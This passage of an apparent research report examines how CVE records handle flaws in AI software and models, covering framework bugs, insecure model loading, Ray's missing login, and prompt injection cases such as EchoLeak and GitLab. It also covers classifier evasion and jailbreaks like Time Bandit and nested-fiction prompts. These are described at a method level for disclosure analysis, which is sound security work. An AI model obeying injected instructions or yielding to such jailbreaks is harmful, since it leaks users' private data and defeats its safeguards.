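Few findings have become records so far. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that Claude had produced 23,019 findings, and it opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries. By July, 126 of those had become published CVEs, according to The Next Web. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. These figures show that a laboratory can produce findings much faster than developers and CNAs turn them into records, but not how many real vulnerabilities went unrecorded.

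The CVE Program held its online forum on this problem on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants described receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many said their main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to triaging reports. Obvious nonsense had become rarer, but this helped little because even incorrect reports now looked professional. Stig Palmquist, who spoke for the maintainers of an archive of Perl software, said the length of AI-written reports could make even a genuine finding harder to assess.

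Other speakers described delays later in the process. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that a company may find a flaw itself and then have outsiders report the same flaw months later. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign an ID. CNAs of last resort also depend on makers to confirm a finding, and overloaded makers may not do so before the disclosure deadline.

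The forum is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are, because people with a backlog had more reason to attend and the organisers treated their poll as a trial run. A minority of participants reported no meaningful change. Many also said that AI helped them to reproduce flaws and draft CVE records, which may have contributed to the 77% rise in the number of records published each month between July and November. Human review limits the number of records, but the limit is evidently not fixed.

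Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security thought talk of a catastrophe was itself harmful. He argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, so a longer list doesn't mean anyone is less safe. He also argued that only a small part of the list ever needs urgent action. VulnCheck's figures support this second point, since attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of the year's vulnerabilities. But someone still has to check each report to find out whether it needs urgent action.

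### Programmes that stopped taking reports

Some developers have responded by accepting fewer reports. Google suspended product reports to its open-source bounty in October and blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", Markovic reports. The programme covers open-source software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. Google still accepts some reports through its other programmes and has promised an update in early 2027.

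TensorFlow is also a Google project, so the suspension probably affects people who find flaws in it. They can still report a flaw without payment or try an outside platform such as huntr, but they have less reason to spend a week proving that a crash is exploitable. The suspension has little effect on reports of model-level weaknesses, because the programme covered flaws in code.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, first ended their paid bounty, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. HackerOne also paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software. Since 26 October 2026, curl's maintainers have taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts on GitHub, and they accept private reports only for high or critical ones. More than 90% of submissions in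 recent years were below high severity, according to Cornelißen, so most of curl's reports would now be public from the first day.

Curl's approach gives up coordinated disclosure for minor flaws to get more help checking them. It would suit some model-level weaknesses. Publishing a pattern that makes a photo-sorting app confuse two breeds of dog would do little harm, and other people could test whether it works on their copies of the model. The approach would be a poor way to report the painted truck, since anyone who read the post could use the pattern before the contractor had acted.

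### AI companies as CNAs for other people's software

The CVE Program wants the companies that produce many of these findings to do more of the checking. Its six-month pilot lets developers of the most advanced models assign some CVE IDs for other makers' products. It will then review the results and decide whether to continue.

Under the CVE Program's conditions, a person at the AI company must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence. It must check for duplicates, name the type of weakness, and identify the product by its repository or download, with the affected versions. It should also propose a fix where it can. If an attack works only in a setup that the maker doesn't support, the company should not assign an ID. These conditions answer many of the complaints at the forum, but they bind only the few companies that take part, so anyone else with an AI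 tool can still send unchecked reports.

The programme recommends that participants choose important software to test, including products whose makers don't respond and areas where a bug bounty has closed. That could make up for some of the lost bounties, but probably not for Google's, because Google is a CNA and participants must let it assign the IDs for its own products.

The conditions are much easier to meet for code than for models. An AI company could identify a public file of weights by its download page and list the affected releases, so the pilot doesn't rule out a record for a backdoored model. But the company would struggle to list versions of a hosted model that changes every week, and it could rarely propose a fix for evasion attacks. The pilot will therefore probably add mostly software flaws to the CVE list.

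### What the NVD no longer adds

Once a CNA publishes a record, the next limit is how many records NIST can analyse. NIST reported in an April 2026 notice that it analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It moved all backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth of NIST told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

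The problem has become much worse since then. At its 2025 pace, NIST could analyse about 3,500 records a month, roughly a fifth of the number CNAs published in November 2026. Under NIST's new priorities, a record for a major framework may well get full analysis, but a record for a small model-serving project or a file of weights uploaded to a public site is less likely to qualify.

A record without a standard list of products may never reach the people it concerns, because the CNA may write the product's name in a form that scanning tools don't recognise. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. If the contractor's customer scans its machines for vulnerable software and the scanner can't match the loader's CVE record to the installed framework, the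 scanner reports nothing, and the customer will probably conclude that the machines are safe.

Few records lack a severity score, because CNAs and other contributors supply most of the scores. In Epoch AI's data, about 6% of the records published between January and November 2026 had none, about the same share as in 2025. But NIST no longer routinely scores a record that the CNA has already scored, so users have lost a second opinion. A CNA that also makes the affected product has an interest in a low score. Outside finders may instead overstate severity, and Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned at the forum that AI-assisted reports can do so.

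US federal agencies also rely less on scores than they did. A CISA directive of June 2026 has them set deadlines based on whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. These criteria suit the loader well but the painted truck poorly, because the truck's driver neither gains nor needs control of any computer. Even if a CNA gave the truck an ID, an agency following the directive would probably give it low priority.

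Records with little detail also make AI vulnerabilities harder to count. A study like Maugeri's depends on the text of each record, and NIST's analysis was one of the few later steps that might have added missing details.

### Whether the gap is widening

Nobody has counted the model-level weaknesses that never received a record, so any claim about whether AI tools are widening the gap is an inference. The gap in recorded numbers has probably grown. If CNAs had published 150 adversarial records in 2026, Maugeri's annual average for earlier years, these would make up 0.14% of the year's total. Matching the earlier share of 0.52% would have required about 570. CNAs may have come closer to that number than the old average suggests, since such disclosures were already increasing, but most of the growth in total records comes from tools that search code.

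Memory errors are also easier to confirm than flaws in a model's behavior. An AI tool that suspects a memory error can run the program, cause a crash and draft a patch, and an analyst can then repeat the test in minutes. A tool could also try a thousand patterns on a model that classifies vehicles and list those that make it label trucks as buses. But more computing power wouldn't settle whether the maker had promised anything about trucks, whether the CVE rule on imperfect detection applies, or what a fix would involve. An analyst would still have to decide. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, told the forum that CNAs will have to choose more carefully which findings to process first, and a busy CNA has good reason to start with the crashes.

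Developers' discussions also suggest that problems with models are harder to resolve. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts about AI projects from GitHub and Hugging Face. Their classifier marked 312,868 of these, or 14%, as related to security. The number is rough, because they tested the classifier on only 100 posts, 18 of which concerned security, and their definition of security includes accidents as well as attacks. In a sample of 753 posts that they read closely, problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, while problems with software often did.

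Nguyen and colleagues also found that security discussions were growing far faster than CVE reports. But they chose their projects in January 2025, before the number of CVE records rose sharply, so the comparison might be different now for software flaws. There is less reason to think it has changed for models, because developers have little to put in an advisory when a problem has no fix.

Few of the missing cases have appeared in other databases. The AI Vulnerability Database, which takes submissions from volunteers, listed five reports from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database assigns its own IDs, so refusals by CNAs can't explain the low numbers. Finders may not know about the database, or may see little benefit in using it.

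The large number of reported code flaws may not do much harm to reports about models. Work on a CVE record for a buffer overflow takes time away from a report of evasion only if the same people handle both, and companies such as OpenAI send the two kinds to different teams. Model-level weaknesses were also going unrecorded long before AI tools could search code, even though academics were publishing many attacks on models. Since a shortage of findings was not the obstacle, AI tools that made evasion or poisoning easier to find would probably add few records under the present rules.

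The effect could eventually reverse. If developers use AI to remove most of the easy flaws from their code, attackers will have more reason to attack the model, and companies that now exclude such attacks from their programmes may start to want reports of them. In late 2026 there was little sign of this in the CVE figures, which were still rising.

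## Recorded cases in frameworks, serving software and AI applications

Many of the older CVE records for AI software concern memory errors in TensorFlow. An earlier study cited by Lai and colleagues found only six CWE types among 104 memory-related TensorFlow CVEs.

A framework such as TensorFlow consists largely of operations, which are small functions for tasks such as adding two arrays or counting values. Developers write them in C++ for speed, but C++ does not automatically check that a program stays inside the memory it has reserved. An operation receives an array together with numbers that describe the array's layout. If the developer forgot to check those numbers, a caller can supply ones that make the operation access memory outside what the program has reserved. The program usually crashes, but an attacker can sometimes read other data or take control of the machine.

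CVE-2021-29512, a typical case, is a flaw in a TensorFlow operation that counts values in rows of unequal length. The caller states where each row begins, and TensorFlow did not check that these positions were valid. Its developers disclosed the flaw in May 2021 in a large batch, much of which came from researchers at the Chinese company Baidu. They fixed it in version 2.5.0 by adding a check, and copied the fix into older versions. Anyone could confirm the fix by running the same few lines of code before and after the update.

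The danger of such a flaw is harder to judge because the attacker has to control the layout numbers. In the contractor's labelling system, outsiders can influence only what the camera sees, so they can't reach this flaw by painting a truck. A company that lets customers upload and run their own models is much more exposed. The contractor and the company would both find the same CVE record when they looked up their version of TensorFlow.

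### Why opening a model file can run code

PyTorch users have long saved models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include function calls. Normally these functions reassemble arrays of weights, but an attacker can write a file that calls something else, and Python will run it before anybody has used the model. NVIDIA also describes models with a layer containing malicious code that runs whenever the model makes a prediction.

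PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that is supposed to accept only a few harmless kinds of object. Ji'an Zhou found that a file could run code even in this mode, and the flaw became CVE-2025-32434. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates the advisory to 18 April 2025 and classifies the flaw as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means rebuilding objects from a file without checking that the file is safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists GitHub as the assigner of the ID, versions up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable, and 2.6.0 as the fixed version. PyTorch's maintainers had released 2.6.0 in January, so people who updated promptly were protected from this flaw before the advisory came out.

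The restricted mode received this ID, even though the unrestricted mode runs code from a file far more readily. According to the advisory, which OSV's *PyTorch* reproduces, this was because PyTorch's documentation had described the restricted mode as safe. Users who knew about the danger had chosen that mode to avoid it.

Developers who build on PyTorch can make its documented risk a vulnerability in their own software. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many computers, had a function for reading a common type of dataset archive. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-57516*, versions before 2.56.0 opened some files in the archive with pickle and others with PyTorch's restricted mode switched off. Loading a dataset could therefore run a program, which users expecting pictures and labels would have little reason to suspect. Python's advisory database published its entry in July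 2026, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2273* (2026) shows. The vulnerability is recorded against Ray, and PyTorch's maintainers had nothing to fix.

The contractor's first weakness could therefore be recorded as a vulnerability in the framework or in whichever program called the framework's loader without protection. Neither record would concern what the model had learned. Converting the file to a format that holds only numbers would remove any malicious code, but not a backdoor in the weights.

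### Flaws in Triton and Ollama

NVIDIA's Triton is model-serving software that can run models from several frameworks. The security company Wiz reported a chain of three flaws in it on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fixes on 4 August in version 25.07. All three (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) were in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. One leaked internal information, and the other two let a request access memory outside its assigned area. Together they could let an outsider take control of the server without a password.

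An attacker who controls the server can copy the models on it or change their answers. If the answers were changed, the contractor's customer would see a truck marked as a bus on the map, much as in an evasion attack, but installing the update would solve the problem.

Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer. On 5 May 2024, Wiz reported a flaw in it, CVE-2024-37032. When Ollama downloaded a model, it did not check the format of an identifier that came with the files, so a malicious download site could overwrite other files on the machine. Three days after the report, the developers released version 0.1.34, which added the check. Wiz published the details in late June and pointed out that Ollama still had no built-in login, so users who opened it to a network needed to put some other protection in front of it.

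### Ray's missing login

The same problem in Ray's control panel led to a public dispute. By default, anyone who could reach the panel over the network could make Ray run a program without authenticating. This is almost the same as the contractor's second weakness.

Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, reported the missing login and two other flaws to Ray's developer, Anyscale, on 28 August 2023 and gave it 90 days. At about the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell sent two reports about the missing login to the bounty platform huntr, which closed both because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. Bishop Fox published its findings in late November, and MITRE published the record, CVE-2023-48022, on 28 November.

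Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray exists to run the code it receives, so anyone who can reach the control panel is already entitled to run any code, and users must keep untrusted machines off the network. Anyscale had fixed four other flaws that researchers reported in the same period, but it did not consider the missing login a vulnerability or even a bug. It feared that a login would make users feel safer than they were. It also conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login as a feature.

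The 2026 CVE rules make an exception for consistently documented, widely known defaults, which could support this argument, but Ray would have had trouble meeting either condition. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, spoke to industry experts who did not know about the CVE or the interface for submitting programs. Oligo also found that Ray's official guide for a popular type of installation encouraged users to make the control panel reachable from every network the machine was on. The documentation had a clear warning elsewhere, but people who followed the guide could easily have ended up ignoring it.

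Attacks began before the argument ended. By March 2024 Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters (groups of computers working together). The attackers often used them to mine cryptocurrency, but they could also reach passwords, company databases and models in use. The earliest trace of an attack dates from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and more than two months before the CVE record. The attackers had probably found the open control panels on their own, so earlier publication might have helped defenders more than attackers.

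### What the dispute did to the record

MITRE tagged the record for the Ray flaw as disputed, which means the CVE Program takes no position on who is right. According to Oligo, many scanners ignore records with this tag, and OSV had no entry for the flaw, so a security team could scan an exposed Ray cluster with a good tool and get no warning.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) contains little that a scanner could use. Its maker, product and version fields all contain "n/a", although the description names Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. CISA later added those two versions, a severity score of 9.8 and a weakness type, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something for them.

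CISA's label for CVE-2023-48022, server-side request forgery, appears to be wrong. Bishop Fox classed this flaw, a missing login in Ray, as missing authentication and used server-side request forgery for another Ray flaw, CVE-2023-48023. The first version of its advisory swapped the two IDs, which Bishop Fox corrected on 4 December 2023, so CISA may have relied on a copy of the original mistake. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) repeats CISA's label, so a search of that database for missing authentication will not find the best-known case in AI software.

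Other databases list different affected versions. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), generated from the CVE record, lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitHub's own entry, which its analysts reviewed in September 2025, nearly two years after the flaw became public, lists every version up to 2.49.2, as GCVE's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) shows. Earlier in 2025, someone had reported in a separate advisory that attackers could run code in versions 2.9.3 to 2.40.0. GitHub withdrew that advisory as a duplicate of the 2023 one, according to GCVE's *GHSA-XG2H-7CXJ-3GVH* (2025). The withdrawal was probably correct, but it removed an entry that covered many of the versions missing from the original.

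In 2026, databases still differed on whether to list the flaw in Ray. Echo, which distributes its own builds of open-source packages, withdrew its entry on 12 May and quoted Anyscale's position as the reason (OSV's *ECHO-de8f-2ad3-e61d* (2026)). Seven weeks later, Python's advisory database published an entry with a score of 9.8 (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026)). Whether Ray users heard about the flaw therefore depended heavily on which database their scanner used.

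By November 2025, OSV and the NVD both listed the flaw, so tools could find it, but there was no fixed version to install. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported a new wave of attacks and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand in early 2024. Some of the 230,000 were decoys that researchers had set up to observe attackers. Ray's growing popularity could also explain much of the increase, but the growth suggests that the CVE record did little to discourage people from exposing Ray.

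Anyscale added a login to Ray in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, but left it off by default. The next day, GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) listed that default as a new vulnerability. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Jonathan Leitschuh with finding it, rates it 9.3 and classifies it as an insecure default. As before, an attacker can run programs on a Ray cluster without logging in. The problem now has two CVE IDs, one officially labelled as a forged request and the other as a bad default.

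Anyscale readily accepted a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and fixed it in the same release. A malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to a copy of Ray running on the same computer. Ray had a check meant to block requests from browsers, but it did not always work. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), Anyscale agreed with CISA's August 2026 decision to add the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack. Federal agencies had three days to fix the flaw.

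The advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) blames Ray's developers for their longstanding decision not to require authentication. Anyscale instead treats the faulty browser check as the vulnerability. Its position is consistent, since it had tried to keep web pages out but had never promised to keep out people on the same network. As with PyTorch's restricted mode, the maker had attempted protection and so had a specific fault to admit and repair. Unfortunately, a developer who attempts no protection can more easily deny that anything is wrong.

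### EchoLeak

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts it should follow. The CVE Program has no general record for this weakness, but CVE Numbering Authorities have issued records for products in which an attacker could use it to bypass an access restriction.

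The best-known of these products is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's email and office files. Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could leak private material to the sender without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak, and the vulnerability is recorded as CVE-2025-32711.

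According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed a fix on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published its research. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Under its policy before June 2024, Microsoft might not have assigned an ID to a flaw that required no action from customers.

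The attack had to get past all of Copilot's several protections. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded content only from approved addresses. The filter and the list of approved addresses had ordinary gaps that programmers could close. The classifier is a trained model, so getting an email past it was evasion. A report of that step alone would probably have run into the CVE rule on "inherently imperfect" detection. The evasion entered the public record only because it was part of an attack that stole files.

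In its official description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10. Customers could learn from this what an attacker might have obtained, but the details of which Copilot defences had failed came from Aim Labs.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that researchers made it work on a commercial product, not that criminals used it to steal anything. It was also less novel than the headlines implied. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks, already seen in a dozen products, that required the victim to click a link.

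Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now removes some links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. These changes make it harder for an outsider's text to reach the model or for private data to get out. As with the Claude Code update, the model may still follow an outsider's instructions, so someone who finds another way to get data out could report a new vulnerability based on the same weakness.

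### GitLab's private issues

GitLab runs a platform where programmers store code and track their work in entries called issues. A finder with the username joaxcar discovered that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, and reported it to GitLab's bounty programme on HackerOne. GitLab, which is its own CNA, reserved CVE-2024-3303 on 4 April 2024 and published the record more than ten months later, on 13 February 2025.

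CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) reproduces the record, which is as clearly structured as one for a buffer overflow. GitLab lists three ranges of affected versions, starting from 16.0, and gives the fixed releases as 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It gives the flaw a medium score of 6.4, partly because the attack is difficult and requires an account and some action by the victim. Customers who run GitLab on their own machines could check their version number and update, which Copilot's customers could not do.

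GitLab described the attack in only one sentence and marked both linked reports as requiring permission to read. Outsiders can't tell from the record whether GitLab changed the prompt, restricted what the model could read or blocked the route the data left by.

In both the GitLab and Microsoft cases, the attacker broke an access rule that would have existed without a language model. Outsiders are not supposed to read a company's files, and GitLab users are not supposed to read private issues without permission. Because the attacker had gained unauthorized access to information, the CNA did not have to decide whether a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text is defective. The maker could also address the problem without retraining the model.

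If an injected instruction only made Copilot write a misleading summary, a CNA would find it harder to decide whether to assign a CVE ID. The attacker would have stolen nothing, but an employee might still act on the summary. Microsoft could argue that Copilot's summaries are sometimes wrong even without an attack.

### What CWE-1427 covers

GitLab assigned its flaw to CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". This category covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. Under this definition, the fault lies in how the product builds the prompt. A chatbot that uses no outside documents can still be jailbroken, but CWE-1427 applies to a harmful answer to the user's own question only if the product mixed the user's text with directives in a way that confuses the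 model.

The name of CWE-1427 is modelled on those of older types such as SQL injection, which suggests there is a proper way to neutralise the input, as there is for SQL. Reddy and Gujral argue that developers can't clean natural language as strictly, because an instruction can take any form that a sentence can. They recommend marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to obey it, but the model may not follow that instruction. Developers can usually still limit what an attacker gains from such a flaw, even if the model remains easy to mislead.

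CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also lists records of this type for products from Salesforce and Windsurf. Salesforce published three on 4 November 2025 for tools that help programmers write code. Its descriptions give the fixed versions and effects such as code injection, but do not explain how an attack works. For CVE-2025-64318, Salesforce states that versions before 1.12.1 are affected, but a separate product list meant for scanners stops at 1.11.6. A scanner that relies on that list could report a vulnerable copy as safe.

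The Windsurf record, CVE-2025-36730, comes closest to describing a weakness in a model. Windsurf makes a programming assistant, and the security company Tenable found that the assistant would follow instructions hidden in a file's name. Tenable published the record itself in October 2025, six months after reserving the ID. The record lists the assistant's version and the model it was using, SWE-1, but no fixed version. It rates the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low. The record shows that a CNA can issue an ID when a model follows instructions from an untrusted source, without demonstrating a serious theft, provided that the behaviour occurs in a specific product.

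Weakness types also don't always carry over from one database to another. The change history in yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303*, a copy of an NVD entry, shows that in August 2025 the NVD added a label meaning "not enough information" to the GitLab flaw, even though GitLab had already chosen CWE-1427. The restricted reports may explain this, since an analyst who can't open them has only one sentence to work from. A researcher who counts prompt injections by the NVD's own labels would miss this flaw.

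### What the published cases have in common

Each case has a named product and a reproducible effect. Nearly all also have version numbers and a developer who was able and willing to release a fix.

| Case | Versions a user can check | What an attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, CVE-2021-29512 | Before 2.5.0, apart from repaired older releases | Reach memory outside an operation's own area | Added check |
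| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Up to 2.5.1 | Run code through a model file | Version 2.6.0 |
| Triton, three CVEs from 2025 | Before 25.07 | Take over the server | Version 25.07 |
| Ollama, CVE-2024-37032 | Before 0.1.34 | Overwrite files during a model download | Version 0.1.34 |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Databases disagree | Run programs without logging in | Optional login from 2.52.0 |
| Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 | None, because it is a hosted service | Obtain private files by email | Microsoft changed its servers |
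| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | From 16.0 until the three fixed releases | Read a private issue | 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 | 1.10.7 | Give the assistant instructions through a file name | None named in the record |

A product without version numbers can still have a public record if its maker is willing to publish one, as with Copilot. A record can also exist without a repair, as with Ray and Windsurf, although in both cases an organisation other than the maker published it. Every case has a named product and a reproducible effect. The case of the contractor's painted truck has both too, so its main obstacles seem to be that the labelling system is private and that it is unclear whether anyone promised the labels would withstand an attack.

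We can't tell from these cases how often reports with the same features fail. They all come from published records, so they were almost certain to have what CNAs ask for. A fair test would compare accepted reports with rejected ones, but developers and bounty platforms seldom publish the reports they reject. The table also omits delays that haven't ended. GitLab took more than ten months to publish, but a similar report that a company has left unpublished for three years would not appear.

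Finders also tend to report successes, and many of them sell security products. Oligo estimated that the computers in the compromised Ray clusters could be worth almost a billion dollars, a figure based on hardware prices rather than measured losses. Reddy and Gujral did not find EchoLeak themselves, but they took most of their technical account from Aim Labs. The existence of the flaws is well supported, since the makers confirmed most of them, but claims about how much harm they did need more caution.

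Failed vulnerability reports rarely become public. Huntr rejected Bearchell's reports of Ray's missing login, and outsiders know about them mainly because Bishop Fox mentioned them in its own advisory. If Bishop Fox had accepted Anyscale's answer and published nothing, the first public evidence of the problem might have been the hijacked clusters that Oligo found in 2024.

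## Cases in which the weakness lay in the model

Some reports about models have also led to public records. CVE-2019-20634, one of the earliest, concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. An attacker could copy the filter's classifier and use the copy to get malicious email past the original.

### Copying Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint's filter gave each incoming message a spam score and wrote details of the score into the header, the technical part of an email that most programs hide. Senders didn't normally see these details, but if the recipient's address didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter might bounce the message back with them still in the header.

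The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes how an attacker could send many emails, collect the score for each, and train a "copy-cat" model on the results. The attacker could then test different wordings on the copy in private and send only the ones that scored well. Copying the model is model extraction, and using the copy to write the emails is evasion.

*PT-2020-10610* (2020), an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, credits Nick Landers and one other person with the discovery. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* cites slides from the September 2019 security conference DerbyCon, but the CVE record came out on 30 March 2020. People who attended the talk therefore knew about the attack roughly six months before customers who relied on CVE records.

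In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that all versions of the filter were affected but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also use a newer engine that adjusts its scores in real time for each recipient. A copy made from bounced messages would therefore soon be out of date. Proofpoint added that the leaked number was an interim score, and that the engine sorts spam and does not block viruses.

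These are plausible reasons to think the attack was hard to use, but Proofpoint published no test of how well a copied model predicted what its filter would let through. An attacker doesn't need an exact copy; knowing which kinds of wording look harmless may be enough, and that probably changes more slowly than the rules do.

Proofpoint's severity rating also covers only part of the attack. The company counted a small loss of confidentiality, because the scores leaked, but no loss of integrity, even though the attack was meant to make the filter give wrong answers. Including a small loss of integrity would raise the rating to 4.8, which is medium.

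Proofpoint didn't offer a patch. It told customers to turn on a setting that rejects mail to nonexistent addresses, so that no other server would bounce it, and said they could also stop the filter from adding the header. Both steps make the classifier harder to copy but leave it unchanged. They are sensible, but they wouldn't stop an attacker with a mailbox at one of Proofpoint's customers from learning by trial and error which messages got through.

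The databases again list different affected versions. MITRE's original record, *CVE-2019-20634*, has "n/a" for vendor, product and version, and its description covers the product "through 2019-09-08", probably because of the date of the conference. Positive Technologies changed this to versions before 8 September 2019, which suggests that later ones are safe. Customers who checked there could easily have concluded that they didn't need to act.

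If someone reported the same attack today, a CNA would probably accept the leaked scores as a vulnerability more readily than the evasion, because of the CVE rule on imperfect detection. The record might then describe only the leak through the header.

### A warning about gradient descent

Eleven days before that record appeared, CERT/CC published VU#425163, the note on gradient descent that Spring and colleagues used for their thought experiment. Four researchers wrote the note to warn about something that academics had been studying for years, so it has no finder in the usual sense.

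Let f(θ, x) be the answer that a network with weights θ gives for an input x, and let y be the correct label. The goal of training is to find the weights that minimise the average of L(f(θ, x), y), where L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Finding the best weights usually takes too much computation, so gradient descent is used to find weights θ̂ that are good enough. CERT/CC considers the resulting model vulnerable because an attacker can change an input x by less than some small amount ε to produce an input x′ that the model labels entirely differently.

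The definition can't hold for every input if ε can be arbitrarily small. A network's scores normally change gradually with the input, so a picture the model classifies by a clear margin will keep its label if the alteration is small enough. In practice, ε has to mean a change that people would overlook or think unimportant. Even then, the definition is narrower than CERT/CC's own examples, which include eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers on a road that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. The contractor's painted truck belongs with these, since anyone can see the paint.

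CERT/CC estimated that known attacks needed between a few seconds and several weeks of ordinary computing time. An attacker who knew more about the model or its training data would generally need less.

The note lists no affected version because it describes a method rather than a product. CERT/CC neither notified nor listed any companies. A contractor that had trained its vehicle model by gradient descent would have been affected, but would have found out only by reading the note and recognising its own method.

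For a similar reason, there is no patch. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended two general precautions. One was adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. The other was building protections around the model so that a wrong answer does less damage. CERT/CC warned that two other popular defences, cleaning up the input and hiding the information attackers use to search for alterations, fail against an attacker who expects them.

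Adversarial training also uses gradient descent. A contractor that followed CERT/CC's advice would have a model that was harder to fool but still matched the description of a vulnerable one. No later version could count as fixed unless the contractor stopped using gradient descent, which had no good replacement in 2020.

CERT/CC left the severity fields blank, so the note displays a base score of 0. Spring and colleagues scored the same weakness 10.0. A person reading the note will understand that the 0 means nobody entered a score, but a program that sorts notes by score could put one of the most general weaknesses in machine learning at the bottom of the list.

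The note was still useful to buyers of systems that contained models. A security team could cite it as an official warning when asking a supplier about tests against adversarial inputs, though the note did not require the supplier to answer.

### Jailbreaks in ChatGPT and other chatbots

In 2025, CERT/CC put several jailbreaks through coordinated disclosure and published notes that named the products. These notes appear in the same list as notes on memory errors in a disk driver and unsafe file loading in PyTorch Lightning, a library built on PyTorch.

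The first of these jailbreaks, called Time Bandit, affected ChatGPT-4o. Dave Kuszmar, who found it, got the chatbot to discuss forbidden subjects by making it unclear which period of history the conversation was set in. According to the CERT/CC note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), OpenAI was notified on 16 December 2024, and the note was published 45 days later.

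CERT/CC confirmed the jailbreak in its own tests. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt and displayed a notice that it violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. One safeguard had apparently detected the attack without stopping the model from replying. This was a fault in how the product's parts were connected, and OpenAI could presumably fix it in ordinary code. That fix would not correct the separate weakness in the model, which answered a prompt it should have refused.

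CERT/CC wrote in its note that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. The OpenAI spokesperson it quoted thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust, but didn't date or describe the change. In the note's standard field for the vendor's reply, however, CERT/CC states that it has received no statement and lists OpenAI's status as unknown. A customer couldn't tell from the note whether OpenAI had retrained the model, changed a filter or blocked a few phrases.

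Three months later CERT/CC published a second note, on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. One used nested fictional scenarios, and the other began by asking the chatbot how it should not reply. The note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight affected services for the first and seven for the second. CERT/CC concluded that the chatbots shared a systemic weakness.

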